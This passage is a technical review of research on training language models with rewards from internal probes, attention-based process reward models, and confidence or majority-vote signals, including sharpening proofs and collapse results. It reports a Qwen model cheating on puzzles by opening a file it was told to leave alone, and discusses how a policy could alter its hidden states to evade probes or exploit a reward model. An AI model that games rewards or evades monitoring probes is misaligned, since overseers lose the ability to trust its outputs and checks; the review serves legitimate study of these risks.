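The rules give no positive reward for maintaining a claim, even a true one that the classification probe flagged by mistake. The original model maintained between 29% and 44% of these true claims, depending on the run, but the trained policy maintained almost none. It had learned to treat every flagged claim as an error, so it wrongly changed or withdrew about one true claim per answer.

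### Why the probes read a frozen copy

During training, the probes read hidden states from a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the policy's text, rather than from the policy itself. Updates to the policy therefore can't change the score of a given text.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a later Goodfire study, show what can happen when the score comes from the policy itself. If $s_\theta(y)$ is the score of text $y$, computed with the policy's current parameters $\theta$, then in simplified form the gradient of the average score is

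$$\mathbb{E}\big[s_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta s_\theta(y)\big]$$

The first term makes high-scoring text more likely. The second changes the hidden states to give the same text a higher score. Training software can drop the second term by treating the score as a fixed number, but a given text's score can still drift as the model's parameters change. Reading the hidden states from a frozen copy of the model avoids both problems.

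Fel and colleagues compared the options on arithmetic puzzles, where a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model could cheat by opening a file it had been told to leave alone. Ordinary GRPO raised the share of attempts with cheating from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Subtracting a probe's score from the reward suppressed the cheating whether the probe read a frozen model, the policy with the second term dropped, or the policy with both terms. With both terms, the original probe's accuracy on the trained policy fell from 0.98 to 0.57, while in the other two cases it was 0.87–0.90. The frozen model was a separate, larger model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing.

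Even a frozen probe can give high rewards to text that isn't good. High accuracy on ordinary text doesn't prevent this. In *How RL Design Determines Whether a Correctness Probe Is Safe*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) added a nearly perfect correctness probe to the reward, and performance collapsed.

Prasad and colleagues also tested whether their reward probes still worked on the trained policy. They had the policy write 32 responses to each flagged claim and used the probes to help choose one. The chosen response properly corrected or retracted a false claim 55.3% of the time when the probes read the policy's own hidden states, and 55.5% when they read the frozen copy's, so a user doesn't need to run both models. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's summary of the work, presents the result as evidence that the policy could change its behaviour far more easily than its representations.

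That is plausible, but the test couldn't have revealed much damage, because a single response chosen without any probe already succeeded 52% of the time and good selection added only about three percentage points. The frozen copy also meant that the policy got no direct reward for changing the hidden states. Prasad and colleagues accept that a policy might learn to evade the probes with more optimisation. Goodfire's *Intentional Design* argues for training on interpretability tools, while the LessWrong post *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* questions whether anyone should.

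### Where the 58% reduction comes from

Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer hallucinations on 999 held-out questions. That figure is for the whole system, in which probes interrupt the trained policy as it writes and help choose the best of 32 responses to each flagged claim. Averages over three training runs show how much each part contributes.

| Stage | False claims per answer | Reduction, as a share of the original |
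|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | – |
| Trained policy on its own | 15.8 | 10% |
| With corrections and retractions placed in the text | 9.6 | 35% |
| After counting the claims they put right | 7.4 | 13% |

Someone who used the trained model without the probes would get only the first 10 points.

The 35 points come from the effect of an interruption on the rest of the answer. The policy makes fewer false claims after the text contains a phrase such as "actually, let me check that" and a correction. Later statements no longer build on the error, and the policy may become more cautious in general. Much of this effect doesn't require reinforcement learning, since Goodfire reports an effect of 24.9% for the original Gemma when the same probes interrupt it.

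The last 13 points are a net figure, because the policy fixed about 3.1 false claims per answer but spoiled 0.9 true ones. The probes caught only 56% of the false claims. Of those, the policy corrected 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled the remaining 42%.

With the original Gemma instead of the trained policy, the system removed about 31% of hallucinations. Fine-tuning Gemma on the labelled corrections and retractions raised this to 39% in a single run, but the fine-tuned model hallucinated as often as before when it wrote without interruptions. Reinforcement learning reached about 57% with one response per flagged claim, so choosing among 32 responses added little. The probe rewards taught the policy something that imitating labelled examples did not.

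### Side effects and costs

A model can reduce its false claims by making fewer claims overall. The trained policy made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original model. With interruptions, the figure fell to 59.1. Scores on ten standard benchmarks changed by at most one point, except on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where accuracy dropped from 69.2% to 67.2%. Gemini chose the trained policy's answer over the original's in 50.9% of 999 comparisons.

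Interruptions derailed about 3% of answers. In one, the policy was describing a real Supreme Court case, *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, when it wrongly wrote that it had never heard of the case. It then alternated between describing the case and retracting the description.

Errors by Gemini are harder to rule out, because it both labelled the probes' training data and graded the final answers. If Gemini tends to accept a certain kind of bad correction, the probes will learn to reward it and the evaluation will count it as a success. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge this reuse and checked more than 500 examples by hand. Grading the answers with a fact-checker that had no role in the training data would have been a stronger test.

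Computing the probe rewards for the first 300 steps took 12.43 hours on 128 GPUs and cost $3,818. Grading the same 9.8 million responses with Gemini would have cost about $344,064 in web-search fees alone, or 90 times as much.

This comparison leaves out the cost of the labels. The probes needed roughly a million fact-checking requests and 660,000 graded responses. If each request cost the same search fee as in the comparison, the labels would have added about $58,000. The saving for a single training run would then be five- to sixfold, and it would grow if later runs reused the probes.

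In an earlier version of the project, Prasad and colleagues had Gemma grade responses itself, which takes little compute, but the policy trained on those ratings hallucinated more.

### The Attention Process Reward Model

In mathematics, a verifier's reward for the final answer does not depend on the reasoning steps. Han, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think*, add a small network, the Attention Process Reward Model (APRM), that scores those steps using the policy's internal signals. APRM has about 46 million parameters, and the policies they trained have 1.7 billion or 4 billion.

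APRM takes as input the hidden states in the policy's last layer and the attention weights averaged over the heads of the last few layers. It first mixes each token's hidden state with those of the tokens it attended to. It then condenses the answer into 64 vectors, which Han and colleagues call concepts. Each is an average over all the tokens, with weights that APRM learns. The same averaging turns the attention weights into links between concepts, and APRM keeps the 16 strongest links from each concept. Eight further layers pass information along these links, and the output is a single score for the answer.

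To train APRM, Han and colleagues sample several answers to each problem and mark them with the verifier. For a right answer with score $s^+$ and a wrong answer to the same problem with score $s^-$, the ranking loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{rank} = \max\big(0,\ 0.2 - (s^+ - s^-)\big)$$

If the scores are 0.5 and 0.4, the loss is 0.1, and training widens the gap until it reaches 0.2. A second loss, the counterfactual loss, compares a right answer's score with its score after deliberate damage to the attention weights:

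$$\mathcal{L}_{cf} = \max\big(0,\ 0.2 - [S(H,A) - S(H,\tilde{A})]\big)$$

$H$ stands for the hidden states, $A$ for the real attention weights and $\tilde{A}$ for a version with some tokens dropped, positions shuffled or noise added. This loss counts for a twentieth as much as the ranking loss.

Despite its name, APRM learns only from whether the final answer was right, not from labels on individual steps. A high score therefore means that the policy's internal states resemble those it usually has during successful answers.

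In reinforcement learning, APRM's score adjusts the advantage from the verifier:

$$A_{i,t} = \hat{A}_i + \beta\,\big(S_i - \bar{S}\big)$$

Here $S_i$ is the score of answer $i$ and $\bar{S}$ is the average score in its group. Han and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.3 for the 1.7-billion-parameter policy and 0.1 for the larger one. They make the adjustment only when a group contains both right and wrong answers. The table applies the adjustment to the first section's answers to "What is 17 × 6?", with made-up APRM scores.

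| Sampled answer | GRPO advantage | APRM score | Adjustment | Final advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound steps, total 102 | +1 | 0.9 | +0.18 | +1.18 |
| Sound products, total 92 | −1 | 0.5 | +0.06 | −0.94 |
| 17 + 6 = 23 | −1 | −0.6 | −0.27 | −1.27 |
| False step, total 102 | +1 | 0.4 | +0.03 | +1.03 |

The sound solution now gets more credit than the one that reached 102 through a false step. But every token in an answer still has the same advantage, so the method can't penalize only the false step.

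The adjustment also has no upper limit. If only one of eight answers is right, each wrong one has an advantage of −0.38. With $\beta = 0.3$, an APRM score 1.3 above the average would make that advantage positive, and training would reinforce that wrong answer.

APRM reads the hidden states of the current policy, unlike the probes in *Features as Rewards*. These states change during training, so Han and colleagues periodically train APRM further on new answers from the latest policy. Between these updates, the average APRM score rises, which they interpret as better reasoning. The score would also rise if the policy were learning to exploit the current version of APRM. Updating APRM might limit such exploitation, but Han and colleagues don't compare their results with a run that left APRM unchanged.

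### What the shuffling test measures

Han and colleagues tested whether APRM uses attention by shuffling the attention weights while leaving the hidden states unchanged. They then measured how often APRM still ranked a right answer above a wrong one.

| Version of APRM | Real attention | Shuffled attention |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 78.6% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, without the counterfactual loss | 76.4% | 76.2% |
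| Qwen3-4B-Base | 85.3% | 75.7% |

The full version does worse with shuffled attention, but the counterfactual loss had trained it to give lower scores when attention is scrambled. The middle row is more informative because APRM could use attention or ignore it. That version ranked answers almost as well as the full one, and shuffling made hardly any difference, so the hidden states seem to have supplied nearly all the useful information.

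The counterfactual loss raised accuracy by only 2.1 points, which is small compared with the differences between designs. APRM reached 78.6% with 64 concepts and eight layers, but between 72% and 74% with every other number of concepts or layers that Han and colleagues tried.

A different experiment gives stronger evidence that attention helps. On the newer Qwen3.5-2B, APRM ranked mathematics answers correctly 91.9% of the time, compared with 84.4% for a network of about the same size that used only hidden states. On programming problems, the figures were 75.6% and 71.4%. But the simpler network also lacked the pooling into concepts, so attention may not explain the whole difference.

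### Small gains in accuracy

Han and colleagues tested the trained policies on AIME 2025, AMC, MATH500 and OlympiadBench, with eight samples per problem. Besides GRPO, they used two related algorithms, GSPO and GPG. The table gives averages over the four benchmarks.

| Policy and algorithm | Average accuracy | With APRM | Pass@8 | With APRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, GRPO | 33.36% | 34.80% | 52.62% | 55.97% |
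| 1.7B, GSPO | 33.20% | 34.19% | 52.82% | 54.84% |
| 1.7B, GPG | 34.46% | 35.04% | 54.41% | 58.13% |
| 4B, GRPO | 45.46% | 45.70% | 61.68% | 65.06% |
| 4B, GPG | 46.41% | 47.02% | 63.93% | 65.84% |

APRM improved every average, raising pass@8 by 1.9 to 3.7 points but average accuracy by only 0.2 to 1.4 points. A policy trained with APRM solved more problems at least once in eight attempts, but each attempt was only slightly more likely to be right.

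The pass@8 gains also come from very few problems. The 1.7B policy's score on AIME 2025 rose 6.67 points, from 20.00% to 26.67%, because it solved eight of the 30 problems instead of six. The four benchmarks count equally, so those two problems account for 1.67 of the 3.35 points that GRPO gained on average. One extra AMC problem accounts for another 0.62.

These counts are unstable when $\beta$ changes. At $\beta$ values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the model solved 8, 5, 8, 7 and 6 AIME problems, respectively. On MATH500, three of the five settings had a lower pass@8 than GRPO without APRM. Han and colleagues report the main results for $\beta = 0.3$, which had the highest MATH500 pass@8 and tied for the best on AIME. They don't report repeated training runs, so some of the advantage may come from a lucky choice of $\beta$. The consistency of the gains across algorithms is more persuasive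 than the size of any one gain.

They also say that answers tended to get shorter, but this depended on the algorithm. The 4B policy's answers became 17% shorter with GPG, while the 1.7B policy's became 22% longer with GRPO.

### Whether hidden states hold more than the text

Han and colleagues justify APRM by arguing that different internal processes can produce the same text, so a reward model that is given only the text must miss something. They prove that two different sets of attention weights can give a layer the same output. But then everything the network computes from that output is also the same, so the difference in attention has no effect on the answer, and it isn't clear why a reward should depend on it.

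There is a more basic objection. A given model with fixed weights computes its hidden states and attention from the text alone. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, used this fact to show that a network's representations of a sentence can't contain more information about, say, a word's part of speech than the sentence itself. In the same way, if $Q$ is the quality of the reasoning, $X$ the question, $Y$ the full text of the answer and $Z$ the internal signals of a known model, then

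$$I(Q;\,Z \mid X, Y) = 0$$

Here $I$ is mutual information. The equation means that someone who could extract all the information in the text would learn nothing more from the internals.

Han and colleagues' evidence doesn't contradict this, because they didn't control for the text. They had another language model, GLM-5.1, rate the reasoning in 1,200 answers from each policy, then predicted the ratings from the question, whether the answer was correct, and its length. Adding the APRM score to these predictors raised $R^2$, the share of the variation explained, by 0.017 for the 4B policy and 0.021 for the 1.7B policy.

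That contribution is larger than it looks, because the partial correlations of 0.33 and 0.32 imply that the other variables already explained roughly 80–85% of the variation and that the APRM score explained about a tenth of the rest. So APRM measures something besides correctness and length. But GLM-5.1 based its ratings on the written solution, so a reward model that reads text might have predicted them as well or better.

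Information can be easier for a small network to extract from hidden states than from text. A network with 46 million parameters would struggle to follow a proof from the words alone, but the hidden states contain the results of a model with billions of parameters processing those words. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) offers a way to measure how much a limited predictor can predict from a representation beyond what it can predict from a baseline. For APRM, that would mean training one small network on the text and another on both the text and the internals, then comparing how well they predict.

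*Features as Rewards* makes a related comparison between Gemma's written ratings and probes that read its hidden states. Prasad and colleagues had the untrained Gemma write 256 responses to each flagged claim. When Gemma rated the responses from 1 to 10 to choose the best, 22% of the false claims ended up properly corrected or retracted, compared with 34% when the probes scored them. Judgements based on Gemma's hidden states were thus better than its written ratings, but part of the gap may come from training. The probes had learned from more than 600,000 graded responses, while Gemma had no training in how to rate them.

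*Grounding Probes* (2026) tested whether answers had support in the documents supplied with them. Given one supported and one unsupported answer, probes on four models identified the unsupported one 88–89% of the time, compared with 42–73% for the models' own yes-or-no verdicts and 50% for guessing. The models were reading answers written by other systems, so the probes must have used information available in the text and documents, not anything private to the system that wrote the answer.

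*Inside-Out* (2025) reports that language models consistently encode more factual knowledge than they express. In extreme cases, a model can encode an answer perfectly and still almost never generate it. A reward based on hidden states might help models express this knowledge, and the 10% drop in Gemma's unaided hallucinations may be evidence of this.

Training a probe requires labels, so the probe should outperform methods that don't need them. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that simple measures of confidence, taken from the model's output probabilities, detected hallucinations better than probes did in every tested model with more than 410 million parameters. Probes could give a warning before the model wrote its first token, which confidence in the output can't do, but this advantage doesn't help a reward, which scores text that already exists.

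## Rewarding the model's own confidence

A confidence reward doesn't need the labelled examples that probes need or the answer key that verifiers need. It rewards the policy for concentrated output probabilities, which is useful only if the policy tends to be more confident when it is right. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, add that the policy must also already give good solutions a reasonable probability.

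### Formulas for confidence

The most direct measure is the probability of the whole answer. If the answer has $T$ tokens and $s_t$ is the text before token $y_t$, the reward is

$$r_{prob} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid s_t)$$

This product is tiny for long answers, so another option is the average log-probability per token:

$$r_{log} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t)$$

Both formulas use only the probabilities of the tokens that the policy drew. Entropy also takes account of the tokens it could have drawn instead. The reward is the negative of the average entropy:

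$$r_{ent} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t$$

Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, call training with this reward RENT. Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, call their method EM-RL. One version is based on log-probabilities and the other on token entropy.

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, use a measure called self-certainty in their method, Intuitor. It is the average divergence between a uniform distribution $U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary $V$ the same probability, and the policy's own distribution:

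$$r_{cert} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{KL}\big(U \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big) = -\frac{1}{T|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v \in V} \log\big(|V|\,\pi(v \mid s_t)\big)$$

Self-certainty and entropy can disagree about which prediction is more confident. Here are three predictions from a vocabulary of only four tokens.

| Next-token probabilities | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.43 |
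| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 2.08 |
| 0.499, 0.499, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.71 | 2.42 |

The second prediction is the most confident by entropy, but the third is the most confident by self-certainty, even though the policy is evenly split between two tokens there. Self-certainty gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, so it mostly measures how low the probabilities of the unlikely tokens are.

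Majority voting is a similar method that compares answers instead of reading probabilities. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) samples many answers to a question and gives a reward of 1 to those that match the most common final answer, and 0 to the rest. TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the policy trains on the test questions, without their answers. The share of samples that reach an answer estimates the policy's total probability of giving it, so the vote also measures a kind of confidence. Voting works for numbers and multiple-choice letters, but not for essays, because no two essays match.

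GRPO turns any of these rewards into advantages in the usual way. The table shows the calculation for the first section's answers to "What is 17 × 6?", using made-up entropies.

| Sampled answer | Average entropy | Advantage from verifier | Advantage from majority vote | Advantage from entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound steps, total 102 | 0.20 | +1 | +1 | +0.45 |
| Sound products, total 92 | 0.30 | −1 | −1 | −0.45 |
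| 17 + 6 = 23 | 0.10 | −1 | −1 | +1.34 |
| False step, total 102 | 0.40 | +1 | +1 | −1.34 |

The vote happens to agree with the verifier here. The entropy reward penalizes the solution with the false step, which the verifier can't do, but it gives its highest advantage to a solution that does a simple addition and answers the wrong question.

### The first reported gains

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 MATH problems. They tested the trained models on mathematics and on two programming benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and CRUXEval-O. The 3B model's results, in percent, were as follows.

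| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Answer key | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Rewarding self-certainty came within 3.4 points of using the answer key in mathematics, and did better on code, which was not part of the training. The model also learned faster at first. After ten updates, the 3B model scored 81.1% on GSM8K with self-certainty and 75.8% with the answer key. One likely reason is that the answer key gives GRPO nothing to learn from when all the sampled answers to a problem are right or all are wrong, whereas their self-certainty almost always differs.

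The 1.5B model's GSM8K accuracy rose more sharply, from 0.2% to 71.1%, but much of this gain probably came from learning to give a proper answer at all, because the starting model responded to chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense. On MMLU-Pro, the one benchmark that kept its original prompt format, accuracy rose only from 29.7% to 31.0%.

Prabhudesai and colleagues checked for this problem by comparing RENT with a reward that depended only on whether the answer had the right format. They trained six instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. Here are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, including GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

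| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 90.6 | 76.2 | 42.3 | 11.0 | 31.1 |
| Format only | 91.3 | 77.4 | 45.8 | 15.6 | 33.8 |
| RENT | 91.1 | 82.3 | 51.8 | 27.0 | 36.5 |

RENT beat the format reward in 25 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark, and lost the other five by less than a point each. So it taught the models more than formatting. However, GSM8K was the only benchmark with separate problems for training and testing. There, RENT beat the format reward by 10 points with Mistral, but the difference was about a point or less with the other five models. Those models already scored between 75% and 96%, which left some of them little room to improve.

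The same researchers ran Intuitor and their own version of TTRL on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. RENT averaged 57.7% over the five benchmarks, TTRL 55.9%, and Intuitor 55.5%. RENT's lead came from AIME, which has only 30 problems. Without AIME, TTRL was slightly ahead.

Agarwal and colleagues found that EM-RL on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model matched or outperformed GRPO trained on 60,000 labelled examples. Zuo and colleagues used majority voting to raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%, although its score on GPQA fell slightly.

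### The sharpening theorem

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that all these rewards sharpen the policy, making its most likely answers even more likely and the others less likely. They prove this for majority voting.

Suppose that the current policy $\pi_k$ gives the most common answer with probability $p$. The next policy $\pi$ should earn as much reward as possible without moving too far from $\pi_k$, so it maximises

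$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k)$$

where a larger $\beta$ keeps it closer. The reward is 1 for every text that ends in the most common answer and 0 for every other text. Changing the relative probabilities of two texts with the same reward would add to the penalty and gain nothing, so the best policy leaves those alone. The only thing left to choose is the new probability $q$ of the most common answer, and the objective becomes

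$$q - \beta\left[q \log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}\right]$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $q$ to zero gives

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A full update therefore multiplies the odds of the most common answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 2.72 when $\beta = 1$. The next round starts from the new policy and multiplies the odds again. With $\beta = 1$, if the most common answer starts with a share of 0.40, its share rises to 0.93 after three rounds.

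| Answer | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Second | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| All others | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

If the most common answer is right, the policy's accuracy on this question rises from 40% to 93%. If the second answer is right, accuracy falls from 35% to about 4%. The reward rises by the same amount in both cases, so it can't be used to tell whether accuracy is improving. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning (2026)* describes the same loop in TTRL, where a popular wrong answer is rewarded in each round and so gets more votes, and proposes checking answers with outside tools.

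In the long run, each full update multiplies the combined probability of all the other answers by about $e^{-1/\beta}$, or 0.37 in this example, so the policy converges on a single answer. It can still produce different texts that lead to that answer, because their relative probabilities stay the same.

A similar calculation works for confidence in whole texts. If the reward is the total log-probability of the text under $\pi_k$, the best next policy is

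$$\pi_{k+1}(y) \propto \pi_k(y)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, each round squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. After three rounds, three texts that started with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 end up at 0.73, 0.25 and 0.02. Lowering the sampling temperature has a similar effect, but training changes the model itself.

The argument is less complete for the other confidence rewards. He and colleagues offer a proof sketch that assumes a more probable text always earns a higher reward. They acknowledge that this isn't true of self-certainty, and it isn't always true of token entropy either. The entropy at a position depends only on the text before it, so two answers that differ only in their last token earn the same reward, even if one is much more probable.

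### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that the same answer wins every vote, which may not hold when the sample is small. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this sampling noise from cases in which the policy favours a wrong answer. More samples reduce only the noise. If a question has two possible answers and the policy gives the right one less than half the time, more samples make the vote less accurate. For example, if the policy is right 45% of the time, a vote of nine samples is right 38% of the time, and a vote of 101 is right only about 16% of the time.

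The theorem also assumes that every update makes real progress towards the best policy. An update that covers only a tenth of the distance would raise the share from 0.40 to 0.42 in the first round, instead of to 0.64. The policy still converges as long as this fraction doesn't shrink towards zero, but more slowly.

Finally, the penalty in each round is measured from the current policy, whereas in standard training it is measured from a fixed starting model. With a fixed starting model, the odds could grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ only once, so the share in the example would stop at 0.64. This limit matters only if the penalty is strong. Zhao and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.005 in their main experiments, which would allow the odds to grow by a factor of $e^{200}$, so the share could get very close to 1.

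He et al. tested the prediction by training on four MATH500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 samples per step. At the start, the most common answer to each problem made up between 7% and 15% of the samples. That answer remained the most common throughout training, and after 50 steps it made up at least 98.5% of the samples on every problem.

### Rise and collapse

To study longer training, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. They compared rewards based on majority voting with rewards based on the correct answers, and tested both trained models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. At first, the model trained with majority voting did as well as the other or better. Later, its reward kept rising while its accuracy on the benchmarks fell, and the majority-vote rewards agreed less and less often with those based on the correct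 answers.

They then looked for settings that would prevent the decline.

| Setting | Effect with majority voting |
|---|---|
| 32 samples per problem | Collapse within 180 steps |
| 16 samples per problem | Collapse within 220 steps |
| 8 samples or fewer | Stable for one pass through the data |
| Many small updates from each batch of samples | Collapse within 20 steps |
| Penalty for leaving the starting model, $\beta = 0.005$ | Collapse about 40 steps later |

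Using more samples for the vote made things worse, perhaps because a less noisy vote reflects the policy's mistakes more closely. Making many updates from one batch means the rewards come from an outdated policy. Even with all the most stable settings combined, the policy collapsed in a longer run after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

They conclude that rewards of this kind inevitably lead to collapse, which is too strong given their own results. Training on self-certainty with a penalty for moving away from the starting model did not collapse in their runs, although it didn't improve the policy much either. Training on very small sets of problems also avoided collapse.

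The first papers may have been so positive partly because their training runs ended before any decline in performance began. Intuitor used 128 problems per update, so one pass through its 7,500 training problems takes only about 59 updates.

The theorem alone doesn't explain the decline. If the most common answer to each question never changed, training would make the policy give that answer every time, and its accuracy would settle at that of the starting model's majority vote. This is usually higher than the accuracy of a single sample, so sharpening alone should make accuracy rise and then level off. Accuracy can collapse only if the most common answers become less accurate.

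They can also improve. He et al. compared TTRL-trained policies with the majority vote of 1,024 samples from the starting models.

| Starting model | Majority vote before training | Single attempt after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.3% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.8% | 68.1% |

They give the benchmark as AIME 2024, but both scores after training match those Zuo and colleagues reported for AMC, so the label is probably a mistake. Either way, the trained policies scored higher than pure sharpening would allow. Part of the gain may come from learning to format answers, but the most common answer must have changed from wrong to right on many questions.

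Both changes are possible because an update that makes one answer more likely also affects the policy's answers to other questions. The update may strengthen a sound method that also works on those questions, or a flawed pattern that spreads to them. In the worst case, a policy that answered "0" to every question would receive the maximum reward from majority voting. Because all its answers would earn the same reward, GRPO would have no signal for correcting the policy.

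In an extreme test, He and colleagues held one vote on each of 1,024 problems, then made 1,024 updates using those same votes. The model's agreement with the votes reached 100%, while its accuracy on all three benchmarks fell to zero.

### Short answers and repeated text

He and colleagues also compared majority voting with four confidence rewards, tuning the settings for each separately. Models trained with majority voting or self-certainty declined slowly and didn't collapse in the first pass through the data. The probability reward made answers very short. Average log-probability and token entropy made answers repetitive.

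The difference arises because the probability reward multiplies token probabilities, which are below 1, so every extra token lowers it. A careless answer of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.90, earns $0.90^{20} \approx 0.12$. A careful answer of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.98, earns $0.98^{200} \approx 0.018$. The careless answer earns about seven times as much, even though the policy was less sure of each token, so the easiest way to raise this reward is to leave out the reasoning.

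Averages have the opposite weakness. Suppose that a solution has 100 tokens with an average entropy of 0.40. The policy then adds 300 tokens of repeated text, which are easy to predict and have an entropy of only 0.01 each. The new average is

$$\frac{100(0.40) + 300(0.01)}{400} \approx 0.11$$

The reward rises from −0.40 to −0.11 even though the solution does not change. In an extreme case, Zhao and colleagues saw an entropy reward lead Qwen2.5-1.5B to repeat a single character.

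Average log-probability is one of the two rewards that led to repetition, although He and colleagues suggest averaging as a cure for short answers. Adding up the entropies instead of averaging them favours short answers again. In the example, the padding would raise the total entropy from 40 to 43 and so lower the reward, but any extra step of real reasoning would also lower it. Yang, Fu and colleagues write both of EM-RL's rewards as totals, so in that form EM-RL should tend towards short answers rather than repetition.

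Self-certainty is also an average, so its formula doesn't rule out padding. He et al. suggest that self-certainty pushes the policy less aggressively than the probability reward does. In Intuitor's tests, a policy learned to pad its answers when a frozen copy of the model computed self-certainty.

Another option is to reward confidence only where it is informative. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that confidence in the last few tokens of a response, where the final answer usually is, correlated most strongly with accuracy, while confidence in the early tokens correlated little. Measuring only the final tokens would stop the policy from increasing its reward by padding the middle of its reasoning, but it could still do so by becoming more certain of a wrong answer.

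### Training on one problem at a time

Experiments on single problems show more directly whether a confidence reward corrects mistakes. He et al. trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each of 25 randomly chosen MATH500 problems for 100 steps, with average log-probability as the reward. They then checked the answer each copy gave when it chose the most probable token at every position.

Training changed whether the top answer was correct on only three of the 25 problems. Two went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. On the other 22, the model became more confident, but whether its top answer was correct didn't change. The outcome seemed to depend on whether the sample with the highest reward was usually correct. In the two problems that improved, it mostly was, even though the top answer started out wrong. In the one that got worse, it kept switching between right and wrong.

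The researchers also trained on six problems where the highest-reward sample was mostly wrong, again one at a time, and tested each policy on two problems it hadn't trained on. The policies became more confident in their mistakes on the training problems, but the answers to both test problems went from wrong to right. This supports the idea that sharpening on one question carries over to others. However, the same two test problems had also gone from wrong to right in the first experiment, so the model was already close to solving them. The result doesn't show whether training on wrong answers would help with problems chosen at random.

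## When internal signals improve reasoning

Confidence rewards have raised accuracy in some training runs and sharply lowered it in others, sometimes with the same reward formula. To find out why, researchers have varied the starting model, the training problems, the task and the source of the reward.

### Confidence that tracks correctness

Confidence rewards make a policy more likely to give the answers it already prefers, so they should help most when the policy is usually more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. He et al. propose a way to test a model for this before expensive training. They train the model with majority votes as the reward and count the updates until it collapses. They call this count the Model Collapse Step.

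They define collapse in terms of reward accuracy, the share of sampled answers that get the same reward from the majority vote as from the answer key. Suppose that five of eight samples answer 12, three answer 15, and the right answer is 20. The vote wrongly rewards the five 12s but correctly gives the 15s nothing, so reward accuracy is 3/8. If all eight samples agree on a wrong answer, reward accuracy is zero. The Model Collapse Step is the update at which reward accuracy drops below 1%. In practice, almost all of the policy's samples for a question then agree on an answer, which is almost always wrong.

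He and colleagues measured this for seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. They also trained each model with the answer key for one pass through DAPO-17k. Models that took longer to collapse gained more on AIME 2024 from this second training. The collapse step predicted these gains better than the gap between pass@256 and pass@1, a common estimate of what a model could learn to do reliably. The fastest version of the test used about 1.2 billion tokens for all seven models, compared with 6.7 billion for the full training runs.

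Seven models provide only weak evidence for this correlation. Three collapsed after 14 to 22 updates and the other four after 112 to 195, so the correlation may mostly reflect a difference between two groups. The training needs no answer key, but computing reward accuracy does, although He et al. say the test can be done without one. Measuring pass@256 on the 30 AIME problems takes about a third as many sampled answers as the test and no training, so it may still be useful as a rough first check.

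A model's earlier training greatly affected whether and when it collapsed. Reward accuracy for Qwen2.5-1.5B fell almost to zero by update 200, while a Qwen model of the same size trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions stayed above 80%. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by update 40, while a fine-tuned version improved at first and collapsed later. Larger models didn't last longer: Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed well before Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

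### Small datasets and test-time training

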